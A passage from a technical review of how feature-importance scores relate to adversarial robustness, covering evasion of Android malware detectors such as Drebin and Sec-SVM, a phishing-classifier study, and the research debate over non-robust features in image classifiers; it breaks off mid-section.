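The repaired scores are also limited because they divide credit among single features even when only groups of features can change the result. In the three-vote ensemble, each feature gets a score of 1/3, although an attacker who controls only one feature cannot change the result. The contrastive explanations, {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, show which combinations an attacker would need to control.

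## Android malware detection and whether importance scores predict robustness

Attackers can often get a malicious app past a detector by changing a few features together, even if no single change would be enough. Measuring how many changes a detector withstands can take thousands of calculations per app, whereas an attribution takes one or a few. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) tested whether developers could use attributions to pick the most robust of several detectors. They found that detectors with evenly spread attributions tend to be harder to evade. However, the attributions that worked best give a score of zero to every feature that the attacker in the study could add.

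### Drebin and an attacker who only adds

Drebin, a detector from 2014, examines an Android app without running it. It collects text strings from two files. The manifest lists the app's components, the hardware it uses and the permissions it requests, while the code file shows the system functions it calls and the network addresses it mentions. Every string in the training apps becomes a feature, with a value of 1 if an app contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. This produces more than a million features, and any one app has very few of them.

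Drebin then computes a linear score,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

and flags the app as malware if the score is zero or more. Features with positive weights count as evidence of malware, and features with negative weights as evidence that the app is harmless. A support vector machine (SVM) sets the weights by looking for small ones that still separate the two classes of training apps by a clear margin.

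Melis and colleagues let the attacker add features but not remove them. Removing a function call or a permission can stop malware from working, whereas an app can request a permission that it never uses. Additions can also be difficult, because a detector could ignore code that never runs, which would force the attacker to alter working code. For an app x and a limit of k additions, the attack is the optimization problem

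minimize f(z), where every zᵢ is 0 or 1, zᵢ ≥ xᵢ, and z differs from x in at most k features.

The condition zᵢ ≥ xᵢ rules out removing features. For a linear detector, the lowest reachable score is exactly f(x) minus the sum of the absolute values of the k most negative weights among the features that the app lacks.

### Three attributions

The study compares three attributions based on the slope of the score:

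Gradient: ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient*Input: xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Integrated Gradients: (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα.

Integrated Gradients averages a feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline x⁰ to the app, then multiplies the average by the feature's difference from its baseline value. Melis and colleagues use an app with no features as the baseline. For a linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every app, while Gradient*Input and Integrated Gradients both return the weights of the features the app has. For a nonlinear detector, these two methods can disagree, but both give zero to every absent feature. Melis and colleagues prefer explanations that leave out absent features because an attribution to something that isn't in the app is hard to interpret.

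For example, suppose a detector has four features with weights (2, 1, −2.5, −1) and b = 0, and an app has features 1 and 2. Its score is 3, so the detector flags it as malware. The gradient is (2, 1, −2.5, −1), and Gradient*Input is (2, 1, 0, 0). Adding feature 3 lowers the score to 0.5, and the app is still flagged. Adding feature 4 as well lowers it to −0.5, so the detector classifies the app as benign, even though both added features had zero attribution.

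Interventional Shapley values would not solve the problem. If half of all apps have feature 3, its value for this app is −2.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.25, because the absence of a harmless feature counts as evidence of malware. But if only one app in a thousand has it, the value is 0.0025, even though adding the feature would still lower the score by 2.5.

Limiting the weights helps. If no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, the weights become (1, 1, −1, −1) and the app's score is 2. Adding features 3 and 4 lowers the score to 0, which is just enough for the detector to still flag the app.

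### From spam filters to capped weights

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace this weakness to Lowd and Meek, who showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could get past filters by adding a few "good words" typical of legitimate email. A filter that sums the evidence can let a message through even though it still contains all the incriminating words.

One response was to spread the weight over more features, so that an attacker would have to change more of them. For instance, a developer can train many linear classifiers on random subsets of the data and features, then average their outputs. The average is itself a linear classifier, usually with more even weights.

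Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, replaced such heuristics with an explicit limit. They measure a classifier's sensitivity by how far the score falls per changed feature. If an attacker changes K yes-or-no features, then

(f(x) − f(z)) / K ≤ average of the K largest |wᵢ| ≤ largest |wᵢ|.

A cap on the largest weight therefore limits the damage from each change. Their secured SVM, Sec-SVM, solves the usual SVM problem but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound:

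minimize ½ Σ wᵢ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), with lower bound ≤ wᵢ ≤ upper bound.

The second sum runs over the training apps, where y is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps, and C determines how much training errors count.

Demontis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM against an attacker who knew all the weights. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless apps. Changing two features cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while it took fifteen changed features to cut Sec-SVM's that far. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged classifier and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. However, Sec-SVM detected slightly less unaltered malware, and its decisions are harder to summarize because they depend on many features.

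Capping helps because this attacker can change only a few features. Changing one feature from 1 to 0 can lower a linear score by 4 if the weights are (4, 0, 0, 0), but by only 1 if they are (1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker who can move every feature by up to t can lower the score by as much as t · Σ|wᵢ|, however evenly the weight is spread. With t = 0.1, that is 0.4 for both sets of weights.

### Measuring evenness and robustness

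Melis and colleagues used two measures of evenness from earlier research. Sort the m attributions by size, ignoring their signs, and let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest. Then

E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · [m − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(m)]

E₂ = (sum of the sizes) / (m × largest size).

Both measures equal 1 if all attributions have the same size. If one feature has all the attribution, E₁ is 0 and E₂ is 1/m. The two features in the example app have attributions 2 and 1, so E₁ = 2/3 and E₂ = 3/4. With capped weights, both attributions are 1, so both measures rise to 1.

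The study also defines an adversarial robustness metric, which averages e^(−loss) over the attacked apps and over different limits on the number of additions. The loss is small if the detector still confidently flags the altered app. With the loss max(0, 1 − score) and limits of one and two additions, the example app gets (0.61 + 0.22)/2 = 0.41 from the original detector and (1 + 0.37)/2 = 0.68 from the capped one. (The Adversarial Robustness Score for intrusion detectors instead averages the sizes of the changes needed for evasion.)

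This metric depends on the scale of the score. Doubling all the weights leaves every decision the same but changes the loss, so the metric is better suited to comparing apps under one detector than to comparing detectors.

### What Melis and colleagues found

The study used two datasets, each with more than 115,000 harmless apps. The Drebin dataset has 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract dataset has 12,735 from 2014 to 2016. The five classifiers, all trained on Drebin's features, were an ordinary linear SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) and SVM-RBF, a nonlinear SVM whose score depends on an app's similarity to training apps.

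For each classifier, they then checked whether apps with more even attributions also had higher robustness. The table gives the Pearson correlations between robustness and E₁ computed from Integrated Gradients attributions, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none.

| Classifier | Drebin data | Tesseract data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
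| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| SVM-RBF | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Gradient*Input gives the same values for the four linear classifiers. On the Drebin data, all five correlations have p-values below 0.00001. Melis and colleagues claim p-values below 0.01 in all cases on Tesseract, but their table gives only p < 0.1 for the ridge correlation of 0.18. With E₂, the ridge correlations are 0.10 or less. Evenness therefore barely predicted the robustness of ridge regression on the newer apps.

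The p-values also suggest a smaller sample than the 1,000 apps the researchers attacked. The reported p = 0.709 for a correlation of 0.04 fits about 100 apps. With 1,000 apps, p would be about 0.2.

The plain gradient did not track robustness. For the linear classifiers, the gradient is the same for every app, so its evenness does not vary and no correlation can be computed. For SVM-RBF, the Pearson correlation between E₁ and robustness was 0.04 on the Drebin data and −0.78 on Tesseract, where apps with more even gradients were less robust. However, the gradient is the only one of the three attributions that can be non-zero for features an attacker might add.

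Two sample apps illustrate the measures. One belongs to the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. SVM-RBF's ten largest attributions for it ranged from 3.5% to 10.4% of the total, compared with 3.4% to 3.5% for Sec-SVM. E₁ was 46% for SVM-RBF and 73% for Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM failed at 31 additions, and SVM-RBF failed after considerably fewer. For the other app, from the Plankton family, E₁ was similar for the two classifiers, at 61% for SVM-RBF and 63% for Sec-SVM. SVM-RBF failed at 31 additions and Sec-SVM at 39.

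Within each app, the classifier with more even attributions was harder to evade. Sec-SVM shows the opposite pattern between the apps. Its attributions were more even for FakeInstaller (73%) than for Plankton (63%), but FakeInstaller needed fewer additions to evade it (31) than Plankton did (39).

### Why evenness can work without identifying the features

An attribution can help to rank detectors by robustness even if it does not show where to attack them. Evenness describes the weights of the features an app has, while the attacker uses the weights of the features it lacks. The same training procedure sets both, so if it caps every weight, evenly spread attributions among the present features are a sign that the absent features have modest weights too. In the four-feature example, the cap changed the visible attributions from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1, and shrank the weight of feature 3 from −2.5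 to −1.

The inference fails if training treats the two kinds of weight differently:

| Weights | Attributions of features 1 and 2 | E₁ | Score with features 3 and 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −2.5, −1) | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, −2.5, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1.5 |

The detector in the third row has the same attributions as the one in the first, but no addition can lower its score. The detector in the last row has perfectly even attributions, yet adding feature 3 alone evades it. So no statistic based only on Gradient*Input can guarantee robustness to additions.

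Melis and colleagues suggest that future work penalize uneven attributions during training. Training could satisfy this penalty by evening out the weights of features common in malware while leaving large negative weights on features that malware usually lacks. Attributions would then be more even, but adding those features to malware would be no less effective at evading detection.

The correlations between apps have a simpler explanation. Within one linear detector, attackers can draw on nearly the same list of harmless-looking features for every app, so an app's robustness depends mostly on its starting score. Apps with more even attributions must therefore tend to start with higher scores. Part of this may come from the choice of m. Melis and colleagues say they set m to 1,000, in which case an app with 40 equal attributions has an E₂ of 0.04 and an app with 200 has 0.2. Evenness would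 then partly count suspicious features. (The E₂ values for the two sample apps instead imply an m of about 43 and 204, probably the number of features in each app.)

### What five classifiers can establish

Melis and colleagues also compared the classifiers by plotting average evenness against the detection rate, averaged over limits of 1 to 50 additions. They again found a connection for Gradient*Input and Integrated Gradients, with p-values mostly below 0.01. Sec-SVM was the most robust, withstanding more than 20 additions on average.

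Five classifiers are very few for such a comparison. Two unrelated rankings of five items are identical or exactly reversed once in 60 times, so the lowest exact two-sided p-value that a rank correlation of five independent points can have is about 0.017, which is not significant at the 0.01 level. Repeating the training on other random samples adds points to the plot but not new kinds of classifier.

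The five detectors are also closely related, since all use the same features and four are linear. Sec-SVM's designers gave it even weights to make it robust, so it ranks first on both scales partly by design. The comparison shows that evenness can distinguish a detector with capped weights from ordinary alternatives, but not that it would correctly rank neural networks or tree ensembles, or how much evenness is enough.

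A developer doesn't need this indirect evidence for the four linear classifiers, because adding up the most negative weights gives the exact worst case. An indicator that takes little compute would be more valuable for nonlinear detectors, but the study includes only one. Melis and colleagues restrict their measures to yes-or-no features and to attackers who change few of them.

### How capped weights have fared since

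Sec-SVM served as a baseline in a 2025 competition for robust Android malware detectors. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report results for their winning entry, its rivals, and two tree ensembles that they tested themselves. The training apps date from 2017 to 2019 and the test apps from 2020 to 2022. The attacker could query each detector without limit and see its confidence scores. The table gives the share of malware detected, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps.

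| Detector | Unaltered | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Random forest | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| XGBoost | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Capping the weights lowered detection of unaltered malware by about two percentage points and greatly improved detection under attack, but Sec-SVM still missed 85% of malware after 25 changes. In a separate test, where the attacker had to alter the actual app files, Sec-SVM detected 11.7% and Drebin 3.8%.

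DeepTrust uses two neural networks with the same design but different training. If the first is not confident that an app is malware, the second examines it, and if the second is also inconclusive, the system uses the first network's verdict. In related experiments, pairs of networks were generally more robust when used in sequence than when their outputs were averaged. However, the confidence score that the attacker sees can come from either network, which may make a search that follows the score less effective without removing the inputs that would evade detection. An adaptive attack on the sequence could therefore do better than the competition's standard attack.

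Irawan and Atmajaya (2026), in *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, tested linear detectors, including an Elastic Net, on about 100,000 apps. The Elastic Net's penalty tends to spread weight over correlated features. The attacker knew the model and could change every feature by up to 0.10. The detectors' F1 scores fell by between 68% and 84%. This fits the formula for attackers who can change every feature, because spreading weight evenly offers no special protection against such attackers.

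Another approach is to use a monotone detector, whose score never falls when an app gains a feature, so adding features doesn't help an attacker. The detector with weights (2, 1, 0, 0) is monotone. Herzog and colleagues cite a proof that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for robustness to additions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) also builds on monotonicity.

The drawback is that harmless features no longer count in an app's favor. In the four-feature example, a harmless app with features 1 and 3 has a score of −0.5 under the original weights but 2 under the monotone ones, so the monotone detector raises a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues note that an earlier monotone detector lost about 13% in detection rate.

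Herzog and colleagues designed their own detector, MalSets, to avoid this drawback. It converts each feature string into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's features. Adding a feature can't lower any of these maximums, and the final score never falls when a maximum rises, so an attacker can't hide malicious evidence by adding features. Unlike Drebin, MalSets can also use strings that never occurred in training, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period. None of the five families of attack they tested evaded it. The guarantee covers only additions, and they didn't study attacks that remove or disguise features.

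### The claimed overlap in phishing detection

*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) appears to support a closer link between importance and sensitivity. Rajhans and Khawarey trained a small neural network to recognize phishing websites from 30 features of their addresses and pages. For each feature, they calculated gradient sensitivity, which is the average size of the slope of the network's loss, and attribution drift, which is the average change in the feature's SHAP value when an attack alters the input. They report that the features with high scores on each measure overlap, and conclude that the same features dominate both the network's confidence and its vulnerability.

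The evidence for an overlap is weak. Rajhans and Khawarey give no correlation or other measure of it, and they computed both scores on only 256 test samples. In the text, they name three features with high sensitivity (insecure forms, the number of dashes and frequent mismatches of the domain name) and two others with high drift (both concern links to outside resources or redirects).

The attacks also raise doubts, because multi-step PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM. At the largest budget of 0.3, accuracy was about 72% under PGD and 30% under FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the way PGD keeps inputs within the permitted range. A simpler explanation may be that PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. Irawan and Atmajaya, by contrast, found PGD consistently stronger than FGSM.

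One result is hard to reconcile with the study's definitions. The Robustness Index is the average accuracy over all attack budgets from zero upward. A network trained on altered inputs from UNSW-NB15 has an index of 0.92 under PGD but an accuracy of only 0.73 on unaltered data, which would require the attack to have improved the network's predictions.

Even a real overlap would show little, because both scores depend on the same slopes. In a linear model, a feature's gradient sensitivity is proportional to |wᵢ|. FGSM moves every feature by the same amount t, so the feature's interventional SHAP value changes by t·|wᵢ|. Both scores therefore rank the features in the same order on any dataset, including features that contribute nothing to accuracy and features that no attacker can change.

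## Image classifiers and features that predict well but are easily attacked

An attacker can often succeed through features that contribute little to accuracy, as the toy classifier's x2 and the timing of network packets showed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the opposite claim about image classifiers, arguing that they are easy to attack because they rely on features that do predict the label. If so, their adversarial sensitivity results from the importance of those features.

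However, in this claim Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function that turns a whole image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it looks, rather than for a single input variable. The input variables of an image classifier are pixels, and a single pixel rarely matters much, although the sensitivity maps of tree ensembles showed some exceptions. Calling the functions "patterns" avoids confusing them with pixels.

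### Useful and robustly useful patterns

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each pattern f so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Ilyas and colleagues then define two quantities:

usefulness of f = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness of f = E[ lowest value of y · f(z) over all permitted changes z of x ].

A pattern is ρ-useful if its usefulness is at least ρ, and γ-robustly useful if its robust usefulness is at least γ, where ρ and γ are above zero. A useful, non-robust pattern predicts the label on ordinary images, but the worst permitted changes to those images reverse its correlation with the label.

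For example, suppose an image has 2,500 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Each pixel is mid-grey plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. In images with label +1, half of the pixels, arranged in a fixed checkerboard, are brighter by 0.02 and the others are darker by 0.02. In images with label −1, these shifts are reversed. Nobody could see this pattern under the noise, and a single pixel predicts the label only 53% of the time.

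Now let the pattern be the average deviation from mid-grey, with the sign flipped for the second half of the pixels. Its mean is 0.02·y, and averaging 2,500 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.25/√2,500 = 0.005. The mean is four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the pattern gives the right label 99.997% of the time. After scaling, the pattern's usefulness is 0.97.

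An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.03, or about 8 of the 256 grey levels, can move the average by 0.03 in the wrong direction. The mean becomes −0.01·y, accuracy drops to 2.3%, and robust usefulness is −0.49. If the limit were 0.01 per pixel, robust usefulness would be +0.49, so the pattern would count as robust.

As in the three-vote ensemble, the features matter mainly as a group. Redrawing or attacking one pixel almost never changes the prediction, but redrawing all the pixels together lowers accuracy by 50 points, and attacking them all flips about 98% of predictions.

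Suppose the images also contain a visible shape that agrees with the label 90% of the time and that changes of 0.03 per pixel barely affect. Ordinary training still favors the invisible checkerboard because it rewards only accuracy, and the checkerboard predicts the label better. Ilyas and colleagues therefore see vulnerability as partly a mismatch between two measures of distance. The checkerboard's signal of 0.02 is large compared with the pattern's normal variation of 0.005, but small compared with the change an attacker can make to each pixel.

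Adversarial training should discourage the use of the checkerboard, but *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, shows how it can fail even for linear classifiers. In the example, the attack moves the average to −0.01·y, so a classifier retrained on the attacked images gives the checkerboard a negative weight. The attacker then pushes the other way, the average becomes 0.05·y, and the next classifier gives the checkerboard a positive weight again. In the paper's experiment on synthetic data, a classifier trained in this alternating way had perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs and zero accuracy under attack. Directly minimizing the worst-case loss instead gives non-robust features no weight.

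### Training on images without the non-robust patterns

Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, using a ResNet-50, a common type of neural network. They wanted a training set in which only robust patterns predicted the label. Since nobody can list the patterns in a photograph, they used an adversarially trained network to find the robust ones.

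For each training image x, the researchers gradually altered another, randomly chosen training image until the last internal layer of the adversarially trained (robust) network responded to both images in almost the same way. They gave the altered image x's label. This image had the patterns that the robust network used for x, but its other patterns came from an unrelated image and no longer predicted the label. They then trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network in place of the robust one.

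The table gives accuracy on the test photographs. An attack's size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values, which range from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5 spread equally over all color values changes each by about 2 levels out of 256.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
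| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust network's patterns | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, normal network's patterns | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The result held against attacks with up to 2,500 steps, so a weak search doesn't explain it. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on patterns in the training data, not only on the network or training method.

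The new network was still much less robust than the one that had supplied the patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as a sign that robust patterns alone do not make a network robust. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and explained the gap differently. Under attacks that changed each color value by up to 8/255, accuracy was 61.6% for the adversarially trained network but only 2.0% for the network trained on its patterns. When they extracted the second network's patterns by the same procedure, the resulting images looked like those from a normal network. The procedure had apparently failed to remove the non-robust patterns cleanly, perhaps because robust patterns are partly built out of them.

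### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests the claim more directly. Ilyas and colleagues used an attack of size 0.5 to alter each training image slightly, so that a normally trained network assigned it to a different class t, and then labelled the image t. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", which would look wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

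In one version, the class t was chosen at random. In the other, t was always the next class in a fixed order, so every altered image from class 3 had the label 4.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet consists of larger photographs of animals in nine groups.) Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

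In the next-class version, the visible content of an image labelled 4 comes from class 3. A network that learned from visible content would therefore assign ordinary class 3 images to class 4, and would nearly always be wrong. The new network could have learned to recognize class 4 correctly only from the small alterations, which supports the claim.

Those alterations might have exploited a quirk of the first network, like the toy classifier's excessive weight on x2. Suppose we change x2 to flip the toy classifier's predictions and train a new classifier on the flipped labels. The new classifier may learn to use x2, but x2 is random in ordinary data, so it will be right at most half the time. The same procedure works with the checkerboard. The attack moves the average to 0.01 in the direction of the new label, so a new classifier learns the correct sign and classifies ordinary images almost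 perfectly. The accuracy of 43.7% is what we would expect if many attacks resemble the checkerboard attack and change patterns that also predict the label in unaltered photographs.

A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. They repeated the next-class version but computed the alterations with an adversarially trained network, so the alterations should contain few non-robust patterns. The new network classified only 5.8% of ordinary images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class, as expected if it had learned from visible content.

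The random version is weaker evidence because, as Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage*, robust patterns could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. With random labels, a robust pattern starts out unrelated to the new label, so even a faint push towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. In the next-class version, robust patterns start out strongly tied to the wrong class, and a faint push can't reverse that.

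The claim would also explain why an adversarial example computed for one network often deceives another. Networks trained on similar data tend to find the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The original attacks most often deceived the designs that learned most from these images.

### Attacks that contain no predictive pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted that ordinary attacks use predictive patterns but built attacks that don't. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design from different random starting points. His attack searched for a small change to an image that made the target network choose the wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one. Changing a pattern that really predicts the label should affect the other ten networks too, so the search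 avoids such changes.

With changes of up to 8/255 per color value, the attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD (99.6%). But only 0.8% of its images fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks.

| Source of the altered images | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, normal network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
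| Nakkiran, PGD, limit on each color value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, limit on total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, new attack, limit on each color value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran, new attack, limit on total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The columns show how often the new network assigned an ordinary photograph to its correct class or to the next one. After training on images from Nakkiran's attack, the network had learned almost nothing that helped it find the correct class, so these attacks did exploit quirks of one network.

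A network can also become vulnerable when the data have no fragile patterns. In another of Nakkiran's examples, images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its prediction for almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

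Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every data distribution has such features. For example, the toy classifier's score, x1 + 10·x2, counts as a useful, non-robust feature because it correlates with the label and an attacker who controls x2 can reverse its sign. Yet the score is useful only because of x1, and x2 just makes it fragile. Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh with a similar example and concede that their definition allows it. They reply that their second experiment rules it out, because a classifier trained on changes to x2 alone would fail on ordinary data. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

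Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant that all adversarial examples come from predictive patterns. They distinguish attacks that exploit a model's defects from attacks that reverse patterns useful for classification. They accept that both exist, but argue that repairing defects will not be enough. They also note that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer to other networks nor teach those networks anything useful, which fits their explanation of transfer.

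The reply is less secure where Engstrom and colleagues argue that if the attacks leaked only a little predictive information, the new network would mostly have learned from visible content. Their own network predicted the correct class more often than the next class, 43.7% to 16.2%. But in Nakkiran's PGD run with a limit on each color value, the network predicted the next class more often, 40.4% to 23.7%. That 23.7% is still far above the 2.5% that his new attack produced, so the alterations did contain predictive patterns, though whether a network relies more on them than on visible content depends on the attack.

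### How often attacks use predictive patterns

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks change predictive patterns and how often they exploit quirks of the attacked network. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and measured how much each attack changed the copies' average output. They then divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, so the attack probably changed predictive patterns. A score near 0 suggests that the attack exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

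For a normally trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they counted the successful attacks with a score below 0.1:

| Largest change per color value | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest successful attacks exploited quirks, while almost all the larger ones changed patterns that the copies also used. The score is valid only if separately trained copies share predictive patterns but not defects. If the network design or training method gives all copies the same defect, that defect will wrongly score as a predictive pattern.

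The last row also covers only the perturbations that an ordinary attack finds. Nakkiran used the same limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and fooled a somewhat smaller network 98.6% of the time with attacks that rarely transferred to other networks. Attacks of that size can therefore also exploit a network's quirks, but PGD tends to follow the predictive patterns, which strongly influence the network's gradients.

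A change in training can remove many quirks without making the predictive patterns any more robust. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to have weights that can be changed slightly with little increase in error. Crawford and colleagues found that it reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change per color value needed to alter predictive patterns stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

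The claim that sensitivity follows importance is therefore only partly true. Ordinary attacks on ordinary image classifiers often exploit patterns that matter for accuracy, so an evaluator can't assume that a network's most useful patterns are safe. But a pattern can be both useful and robust, and Nakkiran's attacks show that a network can be sensitive to changes that have no predictive value, which a ranking of patterns by importance would miss.

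Removing the useful, non-robust patterns also tends to lower accuracy. In the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.3% to 90.8%. They also construct a task where this loss is avoidable. A perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists for it, although ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

### Many patterns in the same units

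Neither kind of attack explains what happens inside the network. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has units by giving each pattern a direction that partly overlaps with others. This works well if only a few patterns are present at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became easier to attack as they packed more patterns into each unit, but left open whether the explanation extends to practical networks.

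The attack adds up many small overlaps. Suppose a pattern overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and activations below 0.3 have no effect. An ordinary image might fully activate two of the others, which adds at most 0.2 and stays below the threshold. An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the network responds as if the pattern were present. The attacker can repeat this at each layer.

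Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When inputs contained fewer active features, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable, except for a dip where features shared units in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the two networks they compared, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the normally trained network as in the robust one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to this interference.

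The evidence from a practical image network is indirect. Nobody can yet count the patterns in a ResNet-18 or control their overlap, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's internal activity from a few patterns at a time. The autoencoders were more accurate on robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a network that no longer uses non-robust patterns has fewer patterns to represent, which could make its activity easier to rebuild even if overlap had never caused the attacks.

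If this account is right, it partly reconciles the two sides of the 2019 debate. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates combinations of patterns that are useful elsewhere, so a new network can learn something from them. These patterns may be important to the classifier as a whole but irrelevant to the attacker's target class. Even measuring importance for a single class could therefore miss the patterns an attacker would use.

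### Robustness of an image classifier in 2026

The January 2026 results from Crawford and colleagues show how much adversarial training helps and how much vulnerability remains. They attacked two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD:

| Training | Unaltered | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

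At 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the exposure of all pixels together is about 99% for the ordinary network and 30% for the adversarially trained one. Both figures are lower limits for one common network design on small photographs, and more robust classifiers exist.

### Texture, shape and the choice of test

Attacks that make tiny changes to an image show little about which visible properties a classifier relies on. To study those properties, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made much larger changes. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks apply the same small filters across an image. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and recorded which one determined the prediction. When they gave a picture of a cat the texture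 of elephant skin, a ResNet-50 classified it as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Overall, the networks tended to classify by texture, whereas people classified by shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these conflicts do not measure reliance fairly. The added texture also carried color and fragments of outlines. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more weight than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

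Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, or removed color. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same images. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained:

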